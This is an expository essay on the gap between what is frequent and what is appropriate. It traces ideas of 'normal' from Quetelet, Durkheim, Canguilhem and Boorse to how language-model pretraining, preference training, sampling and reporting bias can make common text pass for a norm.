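# When frequency in training data passes for a norm in language model behaviour

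## What "normal" means and how a language model is trained

In English, "normal" commonly means either that something is typical or that it is as it should be. A normal January temperature is near the middle of the range for that month, while a normal pregnancy is one that goes as a pregnancy should. The two meanings often apply to the same things, and people shift from describing to evaluating without noticing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of human text and from people's ratings of their answers. Both the text and the ratings record what people do, so a model's answers can present what is common as what is proper.

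In *Normality* (2016), Bear and Knobe asked online participants how many hours of television the average person watches in a day, and the guesses averaged four. If that average is right, is four hours a normal amount of television? And should a chatbot recommend four hours to someone who asks how much to watch?

### Mean, median and mode

Four hours looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) put viewing in 2025 at 2.61 hours a day for Americans aged 15 and over. The comparison is rough, because the guesses are about a decade older and the survey counts only a person's main activity, which excludes television playing while someone cooks. On a given day about a quarter of people watched no television, and those who did watch averaged 3.51 hours. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 averaged 1.48 hours and people aged 75 and over averaged 4.43, so four hours is far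 too high for the first group and slightly too low for the second. Frequency means how often something occurs in a stated body of cases, so a claim about what is common is incomplete unless it specifies the cases.

Even for a fixed set of cases, "average" can refer to several figures. The mean is the total divided by the number of cases. The median is the middle value when the values are put in order. The mode is the most frequent value. In UNCW's *Take Home Exercise #1 Answers*, a statistics handout from an American university, daily television hours have a mode of 2, a median of 2 and a mean of 2.97, because heavy viewers raise the mean without moving the median. The gap can be much wider. Answers to Add Health's *How many hours a week do you watch television?*, a question from an older American survey of adolescents, had a median of 10 hours and a mean of about 16. A teenager in that survey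 who watched twelve hours a week watched more than most of the others but less than the mean. All three figures can also differ. The textbook set 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 in OpenStax's *Skewness and the Mean, Median, and Mode* has a mean of 6.3, a median of 6.5 and a mode of 7.

A mode doesn't have to be a majority either. The handout describes its mode as "Most Americans watch 2 hours of TV a day (28%)". Two hours is the most frequent answer, but 72% of people gave a different one.

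### Norms, ideals and conventions

A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do. A prescriptive norm is what people in a group ought to do, or what others require of them. Haslanger (2014), in *The Normal, the Natural and the Good*, distinguishes the two senses of "normal" with an imaginary case in which toxins spread so widely that most pregnancies go wrong. The usual pregnancy would then no longer be normal in the evaluative sense. Similarly, if most people in an office pad their expenses, padding is the descriptive norm there, but honest accounting is still the prescriptive one.

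An ideal is the best way for something to be, which is usually more than anyone requires. A separate group of Bear and Knobe's participants put the ideal amount of television at 2.34 hours a day. Someone who watches three hours misses that ideal but breaks no rule. The average and the ideal clearly differ here, yet the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet merged them in the nineteenth century. Cryle, in *Normal*, traces the medical use of "normal" to France around 1820, and the word did not begin with counting: the anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire applied it to organs that were well integrated with the organs around them, neither dominant nor subordinate.

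A convention is a shared pattern that each person has reason to follow because others follow it. The best-known analysis of this dependence on others is by the philosopher David Lewis. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, because the left is no better than the right in itself but British drivers have an excellent reason to keep to the side that others use. Watching television is a descriptive norm but not a convention, since most viewers would have much the same reasons to watch if their neighbours stopped. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines conventions more loosely, as patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. It then defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it. Norms of this kind can be observed. A visitor to a school could learn that boys there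 must not cry by watching whom the others mock, but would not learn from this whether boys ought to hold back their tears. The term "prescriptive norm" is awkward because people use it both for the rule a group enforces and for the rule it ought to have.

### The step from common to appropriate

With these terms in place, the inference at issue is short:

(1) Most people do X in situation S.

(2) So X is appropriate in S.

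What is normal depends a good deal on the situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) opens with the example of laughter, which is appropriate at a party and out of place at a funeral. An overall count of how often people laugh would not help someone decide whether to laugh at a funeral.

Even with the right situation, (2) does not follow from (1). The classic statement of the problem is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality reason about what is the case and then make an "imperceptible" change to writing about what ought to be, without explaining the step. *Facts, Values and Quanta* quotes the passage and draws the usual lesson that an argument cannot reach a moral conclusion without a moral assumption. In the same section of the *Treatise*, *Moral Distinctions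 not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume gives the example of an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops the parent tree and finally destroys it. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to the victim, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume answers the objection that a sapling has no will by saying that a will is only a different cause, and that the relation between killer and parent stays the same.

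So the inference needs a further premise that links what is common to what is right. The broadest candidate, that whatever most people do in a situation is appropriate there, would make the argument valid, but it is false because most members of a lynch mob take part in the lynching. Narrower premises are more promising. People in S may be following a convention, so that the practice itself gives each of them a reason to conform. Many people may have tried the alternatives and settled on X, which would make their practice evidence that X works. Or perhaps an assistant ought to give people what most of them prefer. The remaining sections examine these premises and when each holds.

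Reasoning from frequency needs a further premise, but that alone is no objection to it. *Facts, Values and Quanta* extends Hume's point to probability, arguing that no probability follows from a factual proposition without other input. Forecasters routinely supply that input. The problem with inferring that something is appropriate because it is common is that people seldom notice they have added a premise, so they don't ask whether it is true in the case at hand.

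People who infer that something is right because it is common often also infer that something is wrong because it is rare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 5.3% of Americans did volunteer work on a given day in 2025, but that doesn't make volunteering wrong. Someone could make the first mistake without the second, by believing that majority practice is always acceptable and that most minority practices are acceptable too.

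The remaining error, treating a description of practice as advice, is a misreading of what the speaker meant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026) reports 16 minutes of daily reading and 2.6 hours of television. A reader who took these figures as a suggested timetable would attribute to the bureau a recommendation it never made.

Few people would misread a statistical release that way, but they often misread sentences such as "Boys don't cry". Linguists use the term "generics" for such sentences, which generalise about a kind without "all", "most" or "some". As Haslanger points out, the same generic can express a regularity, a claim about the nature of boys, or a rule for them. Even when generics describe, they don't follow frequencies closely. In two examples Haslanger takes from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, people accept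 "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than one in a hundred do, and reject "books are paperbacks", though more than 80% are. On Haslanger's account, a speaker who says "Boys don't cry" suggests that not crying is part of what it is to be a boy. Listeners who already assume that things ought to express their nature can then infer that boys shouldn't cry, even though nobody has said so.

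Software that tries to separate descriptions from rules has to work from the wording. The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) classes statements of frequency, such as "People commonly do X", as descriptive norms, and treats "ought", "should" and "must" as signs of an obligation. This helps when speakers choose their words carefully, but "Boys don't cry" contains neither kind of word. The paper also notes that "must" can express causal necessity, as in what one must do to bring about some end.

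### The stages of training

Developers usually build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. After a vast number of adjustments, the model's probabilities reflect how often various continuations follow similar text. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) lists the sources of training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model: large web scrapes, digitised books, Wikipedia and other filtered web content.

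Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. After the question "How much television should I watch?", it may produce an answer, a second question or a joke, depending on what tends to follow such questions in the corpus. Pretraining does not mark any of these continuations as good advice.

The corpus also contains a lot of advice. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that training text already contains people's distinctions about what is appropriate, and describes training as a "statistical registration" of that text rather than an acquisition of norms. This complicates the television case, because people write "you should watch less television" far more readily than they record how long they watched last night, so a base model might well produce a figure below the real average. The model's "should" would still depend on how often people write such sentences.

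A model's "typical" answer can also mean several things. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) considers the mean, the median and the mode of a model's possible continuations, along with the greedy path, which takes the most likely next piece of text at every step. Suppose six answers in ten open with "It depends" and then continue in hundreds of different ways, while the other four all read "Two hours a day". The greedy path begins "It depends", even though the mode, the most common complete answer, is "Two hours a day". The paper conjectures that these measures tend to agree in practice, and several of them did correlate in its experiment, but they could still differ on particular questions.

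Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often with the help of preference labels. A rater sees two answers to the same request and records which is better. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, higher when raters would probably have preferred it. Developers then train the assistant further, shifting it towards answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, and some use another AI system to do the rating.

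Post-training can move a model away from what is most common in its training data. For example, a rater who marks down a wrong sum applies a standard of correctness, even if the mistake is common. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that models such as ChatGPT are aimed at exceptional human intelligence, whereas a machine that imitated the average person would have to make mistakes.

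But a preference label is also a record of something a person did. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to it. A rater who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options or a wish to influence future models, and the label is the same in every case. Collecting more such labels does not settle which it was. Developers need a premise about what the choices are worth to get from "raters chose this" to "the model ought to say this". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), drawing on work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, sets out the assumptions developers commonly make: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality consists of maximising preference satisfaction, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe.

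Spizzirri objects that assumptions like these move the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it. That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because critics can examine a stated assumption, and it may hold for some tasks but not others. For example, a rater's choice between two summaries of a document on the screen is decent evidence of which summary is accurate, but their choice between two pieces of advice about television is much weaker evidence of how a stranger should spend the evening.

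Default behaviour is what a model does when the user has not said what they want. The person who asks about television may not give their age, country or reason for asking. The assistant might name a figure, offer a range or ask a question back, and whichever it does is its default. Every assistant has a default, since declining to answer is also one. The default may match the most frequent answer in the corpus, the answer raters liked best, or neither. A hint about the user does not always change it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* cites evidence that prompting a model in the local language does not necessarily overcome its "cultural defaults".

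## How the average came to be treated as an ideal

Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian statistician who treated the average as the ideal, was also an astronomer. In 1823 he went to Paris to prepare for building an observatory in Brussels. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, credits the astronomers and mathematicians Quetelet met there with inspiring the core of his theories. Quetelet took the method astronomers used to deal with errors of measurement and applied it to people.

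### Quetelet and the error curve

Reviewing Quetelet's book on man in 1835, a writer in the *Athenaeum*, a London weekly, explained the method with the example of measuring the sun's altitude. A single observer may lose concentration or handle the instrument awkwardly and get a badly wrong figure. If many people take the same measurement, they will probably err in different ways, so their errors largely cancel and the mean comes close to the truth. The errors tend to form a pattern, with many small ones, few large ones, and about as many too high as too low. On a graph they make the symmetrical bell-shaped curve now called the normal curve, which Quetelet called the law of error.

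He found the same curve in measurements of human bodies. In letters on probability that he published in 1846, he compared the chests of more than five thousand Scottish soldiers with the figures one would get by measuring a single chest that many times, and thought the two much alike. His argument was roughly this:

(1) When many measurements of one thing follow the error curve, their mean is close to its true value.

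(2) The measurements of many different people follow the error curve.

(3) So their mean is close to the true human form, and individual differences from it are errors.

Quetelet called the person with the mean characteristics the "average man". According to Jahoda, he first described this man as a fiction, but later as the genuine type of a nation, a race or humanity, and as the best example of every physical and moral quality. *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016) quotes his statement that anything that deviated from the average man would be "deformity and disease" and anything that did not resemble him at all would be "monstrous".

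The argument fails because (1) is about one thing and (2) is about many. An observer's reading x is the star's true altitude θ plus an error e, so x = θ + e. The altitude exists before anyone measures it, and better instruments bring the readings closer to it. Heights can be written in a similar form, x = μ + d, where μ is the mean height and d is a person's difference from it. But μ is only a summary of the heights, and a better tape measure would not bring the reading for a 180 cm woman closer to a mean of 163 cm. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, finds this confusion between the two kinds of mean at the base of Quetelet's social physics, his name for a quantitative science of society.

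A bell curve appears whenever many small, independent influences add up, so its shape is not evidence that the average is an ideal. Height depends on many genes and on diet and childhood illness, and these would produce something like a bell curve even if no height were better than any other.

To reach (3), Quetelet also had to assume that each person is an attempt to copy a single pattern. He seems to have believed something like it. Sheynin's *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) quotes him as writing that plants and animals have remained as they were when they "left the hands of the Creator". If people depart by accident from an original design, averaging them is a sensible way to recover it. Without that belief, there is no reason to treat variation between people as error.

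In *Life on the Bell Curve* (2004), an interview by Paul Fleming, the historian Theodore Porter gives two further reasons why Quetelet admired the average. The first is that an average stays stable while individuals swing between extremes, which appealed to Quetelet because the Belgian Revolution of 1830 had threatened his scientific plans. The second is Aristotle's idea that virtue lies between two vices. This is a better reason than the analogy with astronomy, since many traits are harmful in both excess and deficiency. But Aristotle warned in the *Nicomachean Ethics* against taking the middle as an arithmetical mean. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer will not automatically order six, because the right amount depends on the athlete.

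Averages of behaviour describe a type even less well. If one person in a thousand commits a theft in a given year, the mean is 0.001 thefts per person, but nobody commits a thousandth of a theft. Quetelet nevertheless gave his average man an "inclination to crime", and Sheynin reports that the statistician Gustav Rümelin forcibly denied having any such tendency. Quetelet estimated from French court records that the propensities to theft of men aged 21 to 25 and men aged 35 to 40 were in the ratio of five to three. The *Athenaeum*'s reviewer thought that an employer who used this ratio to choose between a servant of 25 and one of 45 would very probably go wrong, but that an employer choosing a hundred servants would do well to use it.

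It is also unclear which average Quetelet meant. Sheynin notes that Quetelet sometimes used the mean and sometimes the median. The two coincide on a symmetrical curve, but Quetelet found that inclinations to crime and to marriage, plotted against age, gave very lopsided curves. He attributed the asymmetry to special causes and did not revise the theory.

### Cournot's triangles and Daniels's airmen

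The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot raised a different objection to the average man. In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843), he argued that the averages of separate traits may not fit together in one body, even if each describes its own trait well. He compared this to right triangles of varying shapes, whose average side lengths generally don't form a right triangle.

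One right triangle has sides 3, 4 and 5, and another has sides 5, 12 and 13. Their shortest sides average 4, their middle sides 8 and their longest sides 9. In a right triangle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest, but 4² + 8² = 80, while 9² = 81. So a triangle with these average sides is not a right triangle. Its area is almost exactly 16, while the original triangles have areas of 6 and 30, which average 18.

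Averaging the corresponding sides of right triangles gives another right triangle only when the triangles all have the same shape. For example, 3-4-5 and 6-8-10 average to 4.5-6-7.5, which is a right triangle. If their shapes differ, the average longest side is too long to form a right triangle with the other two.

Cournot observed that averaging each side across many right triangles does not generally produce a right triangle. He thought the same was likely for the organs of animals, whose mean dimensions could be incompatible with one another and with the life of the species. He called Quetelet's average man "simply impossible", then added more cautiously that nothing so far entitled anyone to think him possible. His argument supports only the cautious claim, that Quetelet could not take the average man's existence for granted. The sides of a right triangle must satisfy an exact equation,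 but the proportions of a body can vary somewhat, and a man of mean height and mean weight is easy to imagine.

Gilbert Daniels, a US Air Force lieutenant, counted how many of 4,063 flying personnel were close to average on several body measurements at once in *The "Average Man"?* (1952). He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and called a man "approximately average" on one of them if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that usually included the middle 25 to 30% of the group. He then removed the men who were not average on the first measurement, then any remaining men who were not average on the second, and so on.

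| Measure added | Men still average on everything | Expected if the measures were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
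| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column is calculated from Daniels's separate counts of how many men were average on each measure. The real numbers fall more slowly, because a man with average sleeves is more likely than others to have average legs, but they still reach zero. Daniels also found that one of the two men who remained after nine rounds, who was about as average as anyone in the Air Force, fell within the middle 40% of the population on only 62 of 100 measurements.

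An admirer of Quetelet could fairly reply that ideals are usually rare, so the scarcity of average men is no reason not to admire them. But that reply gives up the claim that the average man represents everyone else. Daniels's point was also a practical one. A doorway the height of the average man would make about half of the men stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% walk through upright. Which statistic is useful depends on what is being designed, and for a doorway it is one near the top of the range.

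Cournot did not object to averages used in this way. He pointed out that a country's mean grain harvest directly affects its population and economy, and that a change in the mean height of conscripts can reveal a change in the nation's health even if no conscript is exactly the mean height. He also described a French law of 1818 that used the prices of a "usual" year to set a tax on property transfers. Officials took fourteen years of market prices, discarded the two highest and the two lowest, and averaged the remaining ten. Grain prices rise further in bad years than they fall in good ones, so the choice to define a usual year without the extremes lowered the figure and favoured the taxpayer.

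### Galton and mediocrity

Francis Galton, an English scientist, learned the error curve from Quetelet's work and put it to nearly the opposite use in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). As Porter describes it, Galton drew curves of ability and social worth with "genius" at one end, "idiots and imbeciles" at the other, and mediocrity in the middle. Galton assumed that more of the measured quality is always better, so the people at the high end set the standard for everyone else.

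He applied this in his programme of eugenics, a word he coined, which aimed to improve the population by influencing who had children. Its "positive" side encouraged gifted people to have more children, while its "negative" side, in Porter's words, "meant blocking the reproduction of people described as criminal, shiftless, or degraded".

The curve alone cannot show whether Quetelet or Galton was right. If a school plots its pupils' running speeds, the best runners are at the right-hand end, but if it plots their times, they are at the left. Blood pressure is dangerous at both ends, so a doctor would side with Quetelet in preferring some middle range, though the healthiest pressure need not be the mean. We can't judge a person's position on the curve until someone has said what is good about the quality being measured, and Galton had built his own ranking into the measurement by choosing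 "social worth".

Galton was inconsistent in looking down on the average, since he agreed with Quetelet about faces. He made composite photographs by exposing several faces briefly on one plate, so that only their shared features showed clearly. He thought the composite was usually better-looking than the individual sitters because their blemishes disappeared.

### Durkheim on normal crime

Quetelet had argued that every society brings with it a certain number of crimes, and that the criminal merely carries out what social conditions have prepared. His evidence was weaker than he thought, as Sheynin cites an 1876 study by Rehnisch which found that crime was not in fact constant. But the idea that something bad in a person could be normal in a society survived, and the French sociologist Émile Durkheim made it central to *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895).

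Durkheim wanted to distinguish healthy social facts from unhealthy ones without relying on his own preferences. He proposed that a social fact is normal for a society when it occurs in the average society of the same type at the same stage of development. Crime occurs in every type of society, so he counted it as normal. This did not make criminals blameless, and a crime rate could still be abnormally high. He argued that even a society of saints would have crime, because its members would be as scandalised by small faults as other people are by serious offences. He also argued that some crimes help morality to change. His example was Socrates, whose independence of thought was a crime under Athenian law but was something Athens needed.

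Durkheim linked "average" to "healthy" through a premise about survival. He thought that a feature could hardly have become so widespread unless it was on the whole an advantage to the societies that had it, so he took common practice as evidence of usefulness.

He saw that this evidence can be out of date. A practice may have spread because it suited earlier conditions and then continued from habit after they changed. So he also required the sociologist to explain why the practice is general by connecting it with the conditions of social life in that type of society. If the society is still changing, the sociologist should also check whether those conditions still hold. If they don't, the practice only looks normal. This is a large improvement on Quetelet, because frequency alone no longer settles whether a practice is normal.

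A bad practice can count as normal under Durkheim's definition. Slavery was widespread in the cities of ancient Greece, and historians can explain it by the conditions of life there, such as frequent wars that supplied captives and mines and farms that used their labour. The definition therefore makes it normal for a society of that type. Slavery benefited the owners and perhaps the city's power, but a slave had no reason to accept that as a justification. This result is a problem because Durkheim needed "normal" to mean more than "explained by how this society works". He compared the statesman to a doctor whose job is to maintain the normal state and restore it when it is lost, so the normal had to be worth maintaining.

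### The word enters everyday speech

Cryle and Stephens (2017), in *Normality: A Critical Genealogy*, find that the word "normal" entered everyday speech only in the middle of the twentieth century. Before then it was a scientific term, used mainly in medicine for general health and the orderly working of organs, so most people in Durkheim's day would not have used it to argue about any of this. As the word spread, it became vaguer and came to mean both a balanced condition to maintain and an ideal to achieve.

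The Kinsey reports on human sexuality, published around 1950, gave 10% as the proportion of homosexuals in the American population. Porter considers this very high, because Kinsey used a broad definition and the people willing to give interviews were probably not typical. Gay organisations held on to the figure as evidence that homosexuality was normal, since 10% seemed too many people to be a mistake of nature. This is understandable, because their opponents treated rarity as a sign of sickness. But the defence accepts that premise and disputes only the number, even though a true figure of 2% would give no more reason to condemn anyone.

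### Canguilhem on averages and norms

In medicine, where "normal" was already an established term, the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995) made the most direct attack on defining it by averages. His 1943 thesis, later published as *The Normal and the Pathological*, partly targeted the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that disease differs from health only in degree, as a diabetic has more sugar in the blood than a healthy person. Canguilhem replied, in the summary given by Kruse Ljungdalh's *The Epistemological Potential of the Pathological* (2020), that a purely quantitative difference does not capture what makes a state a disease. A laboratory can report that one sample has twice as much sugar as another, but the result matters to medicine because people with the higher figure have come to a clinic thirsty, exhausted and asking for help.

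Bernard distrusted averages, and Canguilhem retold his story of a physiologist who collected urine from a urinal at a railway station used by people of many nations, and believed he could now describe the average urine of Europeans. The mixture would have had an exact composition, but it was no single person's urine, and a doctor could not have used it to determine how any one traveller's kidneys ought to work.

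New Humanist's *What is the meaning of good health* quotes Canguilhem as saying that to call a man normal is "not a judgment of reality but rather a judgment of value". His example is short sight, which is normal in a farming society but abnormal for someone who has to sail a ship or fly a plane. The same eyesight is judged differently depending on what the person has to do with it.

*Reasoning in Life* (Vissio, 2020) explains Canguilhem's account of where norms come from, which begins with living things in general. Even an amoeba takes in some substances and avoids others, so its surroundings are already divided into good and bad for the amoeba. An organism is normal in an environment when its form and functions are a workable response to the conditions there. Illness is a narrowing of the range of workable responses, as when someone can no longer eat certain foods or do heavy work. A sick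 person still has norms, but has less power to change them when circumstances change.

Canguilhem cites the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who remarked in 1801 that there is no pathological astronomy, because physical properties never depart from their natural type and so never need restoring to it. A star cannot have the wrong altitude, so any error in astronomy is the observer's. When Quetelet borrowed the idea of error from astronomy, he attributed it to the person being observed, which introduced a kind of failure that astronomy did not have.

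Canguilhem held that a human trait is frequent because it is normal for a certain way of life, and not the other way round. An average can thus express a norm that people already follow, but it can't be their reason for following it. His best example is average lifespan, which depends on sanitation, safety at work and medical care, and therefore on how much a society is prepared to do to keep its members alive. So we can infer something about what a country values from its average lifespan. But that doesn't mean people ought to die at that age, and a government that raised the average by improving the water supply would not violate any norm.

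Canguilhem's account is weak on illness that nobody notices. A man with high blood pressure may work, travel and eat as he likes for twenty years, so his range of responses seems as wide as anyone's. Canguilhem could rightly say that the man is already less able to cope with later strain, but doctors know this because they have compared large numbers of people with high and low blood pressure and counted the strokes. In *The tribunal of philosophy and its norms*, Chimisso (2003) also asks where Canguilhem gets his norms, chiefly the standards by which he judged past science. In the case of blood pressure at least, the norm comes from patients, who want to live without strokes, but doctors need statistics to show that this man is failing to meet it.

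### Boorse on typical function

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse gave statistics a bigger role. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Boorse defended the view that normality in medicine is a matter of biological fact and requires no value judgement. The theory starts with a reference class, a group of one sex and a certain age within a species. Within that class, the normal function of an organ or process is its typical contribution to the individual's survival and reproduction. Boorse counts a condition as a disease if it reduces some function below its typical efficiency, and defines health as the absence of disease.

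Boorse avoids Quetelet's mistake by setting a goal before he counts anything. Red hair is rare but isn't a disease, because it doesn't stop anything from working. A heart that pumps unusually well is as far from the average as one that pumps unusually badly, but only the second is unhealthy. He uses frequency only to determine how well a working heart usually pumps.

Common diseases are the obvious test of defining disease as function below the typical level. A cold counts as a disease under this definition because, although almost everyone catches colds, most people's noses and throats work properly on any given day. Tooth decay is harder, because in many populations most adults have some. If typical teeth are slightly decayed, a slightly decayed tooth doesn't function below the typical level, so the definition wouldn't count it as diseased. Haslanger separated the two senses of "normal"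 by imagining toxins that spoil most pregnancies, and her example raises the same problem in an extreme form.

Boorse saw this difficulty and added a clause saying that a limitation on function also counts as a disease when environmental agents cause it, however many people have it. This gives the right answer for tooth decay and for the toxins, but only by setting frequency aside in exactly the cases where it would mislead. The clause also needs a limit, since the environment restricts everybody's functions in some way. People run more slowly at high altitude, but nobody thinks this makes the whole population of La Paz diseased. A defender could instead take the typical level from a longer stretch of human history, reaching back before the toxins spread, but would then have to say how long a stretch and why.

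The choice of reference class causes more trouble. Bone thins with age, so an 85-year-old woman's bones may be typical for her age but much weaker than a 30-year-old's. Boorse compares people within age groups, so by his account her bones are normal. In practice, doctors diagnose osteoporosis by comparing her with young adults, because weak bones raise the risk of fracture at any age and treatment can reduce it. Under this standard, which was chosen to suit a medical purpose, many women in their eighties have the disease.

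The philosopher Elselijn Kingma pressed this objection in *What is it to be healthy?* (2007). One could just as well use people with Down's syndrome, or heavy drinkers, as a reference class and work out what is typical within it. Among heavy drinkers, a moderately damaged liver would then count as normal. Hardly anyone wants to define health that way, but the frequencies alone don't rule it out, since they are as accurate for heavy drinkers as for any other group. Boorse can answer that age and sex mark real differences in biological design, whereas heavy drinking does not. That answer is plausible for the liver but less so for Down's syndrome, which begins with the chromosomes, unless one already has a way to tell a different design from a defective one.

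Boorse could also reply that the theory only describes the classes that pathologists use. If so, it may be a good account of what they mean by "normal", and Boorse did not claim that it tells anyone what to do. He accepted that a disease can be worth having, as cowpox was for people it protected against smallpox. Sterility is a failure of normal function by his definition, yet many people choose to be surgically sterilised.

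## What pretraining learns from frequent text

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus because of how the training program scores each prediction. The program looks up the probability q that the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and records a penalty of −ln q. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.69 for a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The program adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over the corpus, which is called the cross-entropy.

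### The best prediction

Suppose a passage occurs 100 times in the corpus, and writers continue it with A in 70 cases and with B in 30. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this function, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the penalty is 0.61. The penalty would be 0.69 if the model gave A and B equal chances, and 0.76 if it gave A 90%. A model that was certain of A would incur an infinite penalty the first time B appeared. The best prediction is therefore 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and exaggerating A's majority increases the penalty.

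For any number of continuations, the average penalty is H(p) + D(p‖q), where p is the continuations' shares in the corpus and q is the model's probabilities for them. H(p) depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q differs from p and is zero only when they are equal.

The pretraining objective has no term for whether people approve of a text, so a remark its writer regretted the next day counts as much as one the writer would still defend. A common mistake also influences the model more than a rarely seen correction.

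*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) describes a model fitted to a large mixed corpus as an approximation of the distribution that generated the text. It distinguishes this distribution from the one over sentences in a person's mind. The two can differ substantially, and larger models have become less predictive of human behaviour.

Real models only approach the optimum. Most long passages occur once, so a model has to predict their continuations from similar passages. Even so, simple counts can explain much of what models predict. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different points in pretraining. Early on, the models' probabilities mostly followed how common each word was on its own.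 Later they followed how often it came after the previous word, and then after longer sequences. Together with a measure of how close a word's meaning was to the words before it, these counts explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

That figure comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards. The remaining 2% may also matter more than its size suggests, because users care about details such as whether a sum is right, which affect only a few words in a page of text.

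### Choosing what to write

The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and other software then picks one. This step can add a bias that the training objective would have penalised. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, software that samples according to the probabilities produces A about 70 times in 100, while software that always picks the most likely continuation produces A every time.

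Many systems choose a point between these two with a setting called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the share of A rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and it approaches 100% as T falls towards 0.

Choosing the most likely continuation is often sensible. If 70% of the copies of a passage continue with A and 30% with B, always guessing A will be right 70% of the time, while guessing at random in the same proportions will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). When a question has one correct answer that most writers get right, the majority answer is also the one the user wants. This becomes a problem when many people ask an open-ended question. If 70% of the stories in a corpus end with a wedding, a model that always chooses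 the most likely ending will give a thousand users stories that all end with a wedding, even though that was the best single guess for each user.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) found a similar inflation in stories by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about birth rituals in four Indian states. General castes, the socially dominant group, appeared more often than their share of the population in every state, and prompting for more diversity did not reliably correct this. The inflation can't be attributed entirely to the choice of continuation, because the training text may over-represent the same castes and GPT-4 had also gone through post-training. Post-training alone can narrow a model's answers. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models trained to follow instructions can state a distribution correctly and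 still fail to reproduce it across repeated answers.

Rare continuations remain in the model even when it doesn't output them. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who by default was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. But the default was strong enough that the model sometimes made the nurse a woman even after the words "nurse and his partner".

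### What people do, write about and approve of

A model could match its corpus perfectly and still be a poor guide to how people behave, because people don't write about everything they do. Suppose diners in one country eat 10,000 restaurant meals and tip after 9,000 of them. Hardly anyone writes about an ordinary tip, so one tipped meal in 1,000 leads to a post online, compared with one untipped meal in 20. A survey also asks 100 diners what they approve of.

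| | Leaving a tip | Leaving no tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meals | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts | 9 | 50 |
| Diners out of 100 who approve | 97 | 4 |

Diners thus leave no tip at 10% of meals but in 85% of posts, and 4% of diners approve of leaving none. A base model trained only on these posts would complete "They paid the bill and left" with "no tip" far more often than with "a tip". Someone who took the model's output as a record of behaviour would conclude that most diners leave nothing. If they also treated common practice as a guide to what is appropriate, they would stop tipping, against the wishes of nearly everyone in the survey.

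Collecting more posts would not help. Ten times as many meals would produce 90 posts about tips and 500 about their absence, so 85% of the posts would still be about untipped meals. To recover the true figure of 10%, one would have to know that people are 50 times as likely to write about an untipped meal as a tipped one, and the posts don't contain that information.

This mismatch is called reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) credits the term to Gordon and Van Durme (2013) and defines it as the gap between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world, which arises because people seldom mention obvious events. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) repeats a standard example, that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe".

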